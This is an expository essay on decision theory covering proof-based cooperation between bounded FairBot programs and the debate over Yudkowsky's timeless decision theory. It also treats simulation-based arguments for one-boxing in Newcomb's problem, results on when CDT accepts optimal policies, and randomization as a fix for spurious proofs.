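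These programs have unlimited time to look for proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considered a FairBot that gives up after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Two such programs cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Critch says he got this wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question. To show that the programs cooperate, he proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies to a statement p(*k*) for each *k* and a length limit f(*k*) that grows fast enough. If the proof system proves, for every *k*, that a proof of p(*k*) within the limit would make p(*k*) true, then it proves p(*k*) for all *k* above some threshold. The two programs can be different, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof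 that the other does.

Critch's theorem doesn't specify how large *k* must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and asks whether the necessary length grows only polynomially. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same kind of game to test language models. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalize the version with limited proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they prove the dependence rather than the outcome.

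Duclaux and colleagues also proved that when Critch's FairBot, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), meets CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. Swapping the actions therefore produces the same match with the players exchanged, so the two programs must do opposite things. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The result holds for every limit on proof length in the proof system they specify.

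### The charge against Yudkowsky

Slepnev wrote that Yudkowsky "just declared the problem solved", perhaps because he thought he was already at "0.95 formality", but this overstates what Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky said that his formula, set up correctly, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. That figure was for how many puzzles the theory answers correctly, not how close the formula was to a full definition. In the same post he listed gaps in the theory. Even a critic who thought Yudkowsky too confident about his decision theory later wrote that Yudkowsky had never considered the subject solved.

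Yudkowsky also acknowledged a limit of the theory in the comments. One reader imagined a tournament in which each TDT program knows it is equally likely to face another TDT program or the program you submit. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 5 each for mutual cooperation. If you submit a CDT program, which always defects, a TDT program expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your program then gets 6, where a TDT program would have got 5, so even a follower of TDT should seemingly submit CDT. Yudkowsky answered that the original theory covered only cases where the other party responds directly to what you do. Here the other programs respond to how you decide, and he said this was one of the open problems on his list.

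Dai defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. At the time, Yudkowsky thought that he had the central insight, that only technical loose ends remained, and that he could spend his time better elsewhere. Dai didn't think this was clearly a mistake even in hindsight, since Yudkowsky's aim was to build FAI, not to do decision theory for its own sake. Yudkowsky had ended his post by saying that a book on TDT might not be the best use of his time.

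The later work counts against part of this defence. Defining "if this computation yields A" was more than a technical detail, because agents that used a natural definition could take $5 over $10. But those agents used logical implication, whereas Yudkowsky had proposed surgery on a causal diagram. When Slepnev presented the 2010 agent, one commenter said he could see how it formalized UDT but not TDT. Slepnev's guess that Yudkowsky could have anticipated most of the later results is hard to test, because Yudkowsky might have run into different problems if he had written out his diagonal.

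Whether Yudkowsky should have tried to formalize the formula himself depends on what he did with the time instead, which Slepnev doesn't discuss. Leaving the work to others delayed it, since a year passed between the formula and Slepnev's first agent. But the idea wasn't lost, and Yudkowsky returned to the mathematics when he co-wrote the paper on FairBot with five others.

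## Two ideas that newcomers keep rediscovering

Mistake #2 is stopping early with an idea that doesn't work. Slepnev's two examples are indexical uncertainty as a solution to Newcomb's problem and randomness as a way to prevent spurious proofs. He wrote that just after a flash of insight, it's hard to notice that such ideas "don't work and don't lead anywhere interesting", but he gave no argument for either claim.

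Dai thought mistake #2 was more clearly a failure of rationality than arguing about assumptions was. He thought newcomers should ask why so many smart people still say they are confused, and whether they have already considered the same solution and rejected it.

### You may be the simulation

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable copies or positions in the world is you. If Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, the simulation sees the same two boxes, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. This matters to a follower of CDT because the simulation chooses before Omega fills the closed box, so its choice causes the box to be full or empty.

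Suppose you think there is a 1/2 chance that you are the simulation, and you care only about how much money the real person gets. If you are the simulation, one-boxing gains the real person $1,000,000. If you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the probability that you are the simulation is *s*, one-boxing is better when *s* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *s*) × $1,000, that is, when *s* is above 1/1001. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the same reasoning to a version in which you can see into both boxes. Even then, a small chance of being simulated is enough reason to one-box, because doing so could multiply the payoff by a thousand.

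Several people discovered the idea independently. Radford Neal recalls in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he wrote a paper on it about twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented it as a solution he didn't think anyone had published, and asked readers to correct him if he was wrong. A blogger called Count Iblis posted it a month later. A mathematics student new to LessWrong later wrote *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, having found no earlier statement of the idea after "a modest amount of research". Neal replied with links to all three earlier accounts.

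The student also applied the idea to counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega runs a simulation only if the coin lands heads, to find out whether you would have paid on tails. If you hear that the coin landed tails, you are the simulation if it really landed heads and the real person if it really landed tails. Each has probability 1/2. With Nesov's original stakes, paying is therefore worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

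exactly what a policy of paying was worth before the toss. A follower of CDT who reasons this way pays, although CDT is supposed to refuse.

### Objections to the simulation argument

Omega might not need to simulate you, though Aaronson argued that it would, because you could base your choice on anything in your memory. In his example, you take one box because the letters in the names of a summer camp, a counsellor and a hidden candy bar add up to an odd number. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know enough about you to predict everything else you do, so Aaronson counts it as another copy of you.

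But most people don't choose this way. One of his readers pointed out that if the solution became famous, Omega would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it. A LessWrong commenter observed that the less he knew about chess, the more confidently he could predict that a grandmaster would beat him. He could do this without simulating either player. Neal thinks anyone who wants to treat the puzzle as a paradox should at least hint at how such accurate predictions could work without simulation or backward causation. He allows for mistakes if they come from something like a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box after an accurate simulation. If the simulation were poor, you might have reason to think it would mispredict your choice.

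A follower of CDT will two-box again only if these objections lower the chance of being simulated below 1/1001. That might happen if the predictor only checked which blogs you read. The advice then depends on how Omega makes its predictions, even if its record is equally good either way.

Quantum physics might give Omega another way to avoid creating a copy. Stuart (2020), in *Outside the Box*, describes work by Patrick Hayden and Noah Shutty at Stanford on counterfactual quantum computation, which infers the result of a computation without performing it. They suggest that a predictor could use it to learn what a simulation of you would choose without creating a conscious copy, though for now this is a thought experiment. You could then be sure that you were the real person, and the case for two-boxing would return.

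Simulation is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that Omega is honest. Omega tells the simulated player that it has already made its prediction, which isn't true yet. In counterfactual mugging, it tells the simulated player that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. A LessWrong reader suggested that Omega could truthfully say that either it is simulating you or it has already made its prediction. Another reader replied that this would change his priorities. He would worry about being switched off after answering and would try to keep Omega from getting what it wanted.

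The argument works only if the simulation cares about the real person. Aaronson assumed that the real person's earnings were the goal, and Neal imagined that the simulation felt sympathy or that you meant to give the money to charity anyway. The student admitted that this assumption might be where the theory fails. But the simulation only has to care a little. If you have a 1/2 chance of being the simulation and don't care about simulated money, one-boxing is better as long as the simulation values each dollar the real person gets at more than a tenth of a cent.

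One LessWrong commenter raised two deeper problems. First, a CDT agent would need to find its copies in the world, and nobody knows how to make it do that. It isn't clear why a simulation should count as a copy when a prediction doesn't, or what to do about simulations that are imprecise or encrypted. Second, the copies don't choose independently, so reasoning about each one separately can go wrong.

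UDT is meant to avoid the search for copies by using the logical correlations between the agent's output and everything else. Someone objected that nobody knew how to calculate those correlations either. The commenter defending UDT replied that every agent needs to reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out, if only to decide whether to spend time looking for a fast algorithm. CDT would need that ability as well as a way to find copies.

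Newcomb's problem is meant to illustrate a difference between theories, and that difference remains even if CDT can escape one example, which gave Slepnev another reason to be impatient. When one newcomer insisted that a follower of CDT would one-box because it was probably a simulation, someone replied, "Not wrong, beside the point." The commenter on Slepnev's list who wanted a general theory, not the right answer to one puzzle, had much the same complaint.

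### Making the simulation argument precise

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) eventually turned the idea into a general theory in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They give the agent a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. They call anything whose behaviour depends on that policy a "dependant", and describe the dependence with a mathematical function. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Omega's prediction is a dependant that always matches the agent's action.

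They then ask what probability the agent should give to being each dependant for CDT to accept the ex ante optimal policy. CDT accepts a policy if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else can't do better by changing its action at its current decision point.

The choice of probabilities matters when the predictor is imperfect. In one of their examples, Omega is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin before predicting. On tails it simulates you, and on heads it fills the closed box at random. There are two common ways to work out the chance that you are the simulation:

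- "Halfing" gives each side of the coin probability 1/2 and then divides the tails half between the simulation and the real person. The chance of being the simulation is 1/4.
- "Thirding" counts the expected number of copies in each position. The real person after heads, the real person after tails and the simulation are equally likely, so the chance is 1/3.

With the usual prizes, thirders and halfers both one-box. But suppose the prize in the closed box is only $2,500. One-boxing is then worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 in advance, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is better by $2,500/3 − $2,000/3, or about $167. A halfer calculates that it is worse by $750 − $625 = $125, so he takes both boxes and does worse on average. So a CDT agent needs to assign the right probabilities, as well as consider that he might be simulated.

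In 1997, fifteen years before Slepnev called the idea uninteresting, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that CDT with thirding accepts every ex ante optimal policy when all the dependants are exact copies of the agent. They weren't writing about Newcomb's problem, however.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to any dependants whose behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, which roughly means that it responds smoothly to small changes. The agent assigns a higher probability to being a dependant that responds more strongly. Nobody has to run a simulation, so this partly answers the objection that Omega might predict you by other means. It doesn't solve the problem of finding the copies, because the functions are given as part of the decision problem.

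The theory also requires an agent to give some probability to being someone whose observations differ from hers, which is an odd thing to believe. Suppose twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear different coloured shoes. Each can look down and see which twin she is, but if she rules out being the other twin, she should defect under CDT. Cooper and colleagues allow the odd belief to avoid this result.

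With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose a twin gives probability 1/2 to each position but cares only about her own payoff. Cooperating gains her 5 if she is really acting as the other twin and loses her 1 if she is acting as herself, so it is better by 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. The calculation works, but it requires her to doubt what she can see on her own feet.

CDT may also accept bad policies along with the best one. In another example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice without remembering the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates.

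Theodora's behaviour is as if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority with probability 5/6, doing the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT then accepts three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| About 0.88 | About 2.19, the highest possible |
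| 0 | About 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | About 1.68, the lowest possible |

If Dorothea expects always to defect, one simulation that cooperates can't change the majority, so she has no reason to cooperate. At 0.36, cooperating and defecting look equally good to her, so she has no reason to change even though her policy is the worst available. The theorem guarantees that a CDT agent will accept the best policy, but the agent still needs some other way to choose it.

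In some problems, a CDT agent rejects the best policy whatever reasonable probabilities it uses. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0 and poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow it, you expect the wine to be safe, so drinking looks better if you are the real person. If you are the simulation, your choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink anyway. A CDT agent would therefore drink. The theorem doesn't apply because the predictor's behaviour isn't smooth. It jumps from never poisoning the wine to always poisoning it as soon as your chance of drinking rises above zero.

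The warning about copies that don't choose independently also turned out to be right. In another game, you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, you should each pick a box at random. You then find the $3 half the time and make 50 cents on average, and CDT allows this policy.

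When your random choices always match, you can only pick the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. But if you expect to take neither, each box has a 1/2 chance of holding $3, and paying $1 for one seems worthwhile. A CDT agent therefore can't settle on taking neither.

Slepnev was right that the idea alone doesn't give a complete decision theory. But it answers Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates you, and it led to theorems about when CDT accepts the best policy.

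### Acting at random

Slepnev's other example is randomness, which is meant to fix agents that take $5 over $10 because of spurious proofs. Suppose that, 1% of the time, a random event V makes the agent do the opposite of what it decided. Each action then has some chance of happening, so the agent can compare its average payoff when it takes the $5 with its average when it takes the $10. These averages are $5 and $10, and no spurious proof can change them, so the repair works for this simple problem.

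Cousin_it explained his objection in March 2012, in the comments on his post about spurious proofs. If the agent's output is partly random, "the agent takes action 1" is no longer a purely logical statement, but he thought conditional averages could handle this. The harder question was how many independent copies of V the world contains.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to one-box, and V reverses its decision 1% of the time. The average payoffs depend on whether the world program's two calls to the agent, one for the prediction and one for the choice, share V:

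| | Both calls share one V | Each call has its own V |
|---|---|---|
| The actual choice is one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| The actual choice is both boxes | $1,000 | $991,000 |

With a shared V, a reversal changes the prediction and the choice together, so one-boxing does better on average. But whoever wrote the problem had to connect both calls to the same V, which amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. Slepnev, whose 2010 agent could find its own copies, called this an abuse of the problem's formulation.

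With separate Vs, reversing the actual choice doesn't affect the prediction. The closed box is full 99% of the time either way, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average, as it does in CDT. If the agent had decided to two-box, one-boxing would average $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. To see why it should one-box, the agent has to work out how its decision itself is connected to the prediction, which is the same logical question it faced without the randomness.

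His point is a good objection to simply adding a random number generator, but it doesn't rule out pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates by a fixed rule but which look random to anyone without enough computing power to predict them. If the rule is part of the agent's code, two copies with the same input get the same numbers, and nobody has to connect them by hand. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, later worked on this kind of pseudorandomization. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, likened it to "playing chicken". Both methods stop the agent from ruling out one of its own actions in advance, but an agent that acts randomly sometimes does what it decided not to do, while one that plays chicken never has to carry out its threat.

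Pseudorandom numbers make the agent's output a mathematical fact again, so to work out conditional averages, the agent needs a way to assign probabilities to facts it hasn't calculated. Dai had left this task, among others, to his "mathematical intuition subroutine".

Even a small amount of randomness can also lower an agent's payoff. An agent with a 1% chance of drinking the wine by accident can't follow the policy of certainly not drinking it, so the predictor always poisons the bottle, and the agent's expected payoff is 0.01 × (−100) = −1 instead of 0. An agent whose only random numbers are pseudorandom gets the same numbers as its simulation. This helps it in Newcomb's problem, but in the game with the hidden $3 it picks the same box as its simulation every time and loses $1 whenever it plays.
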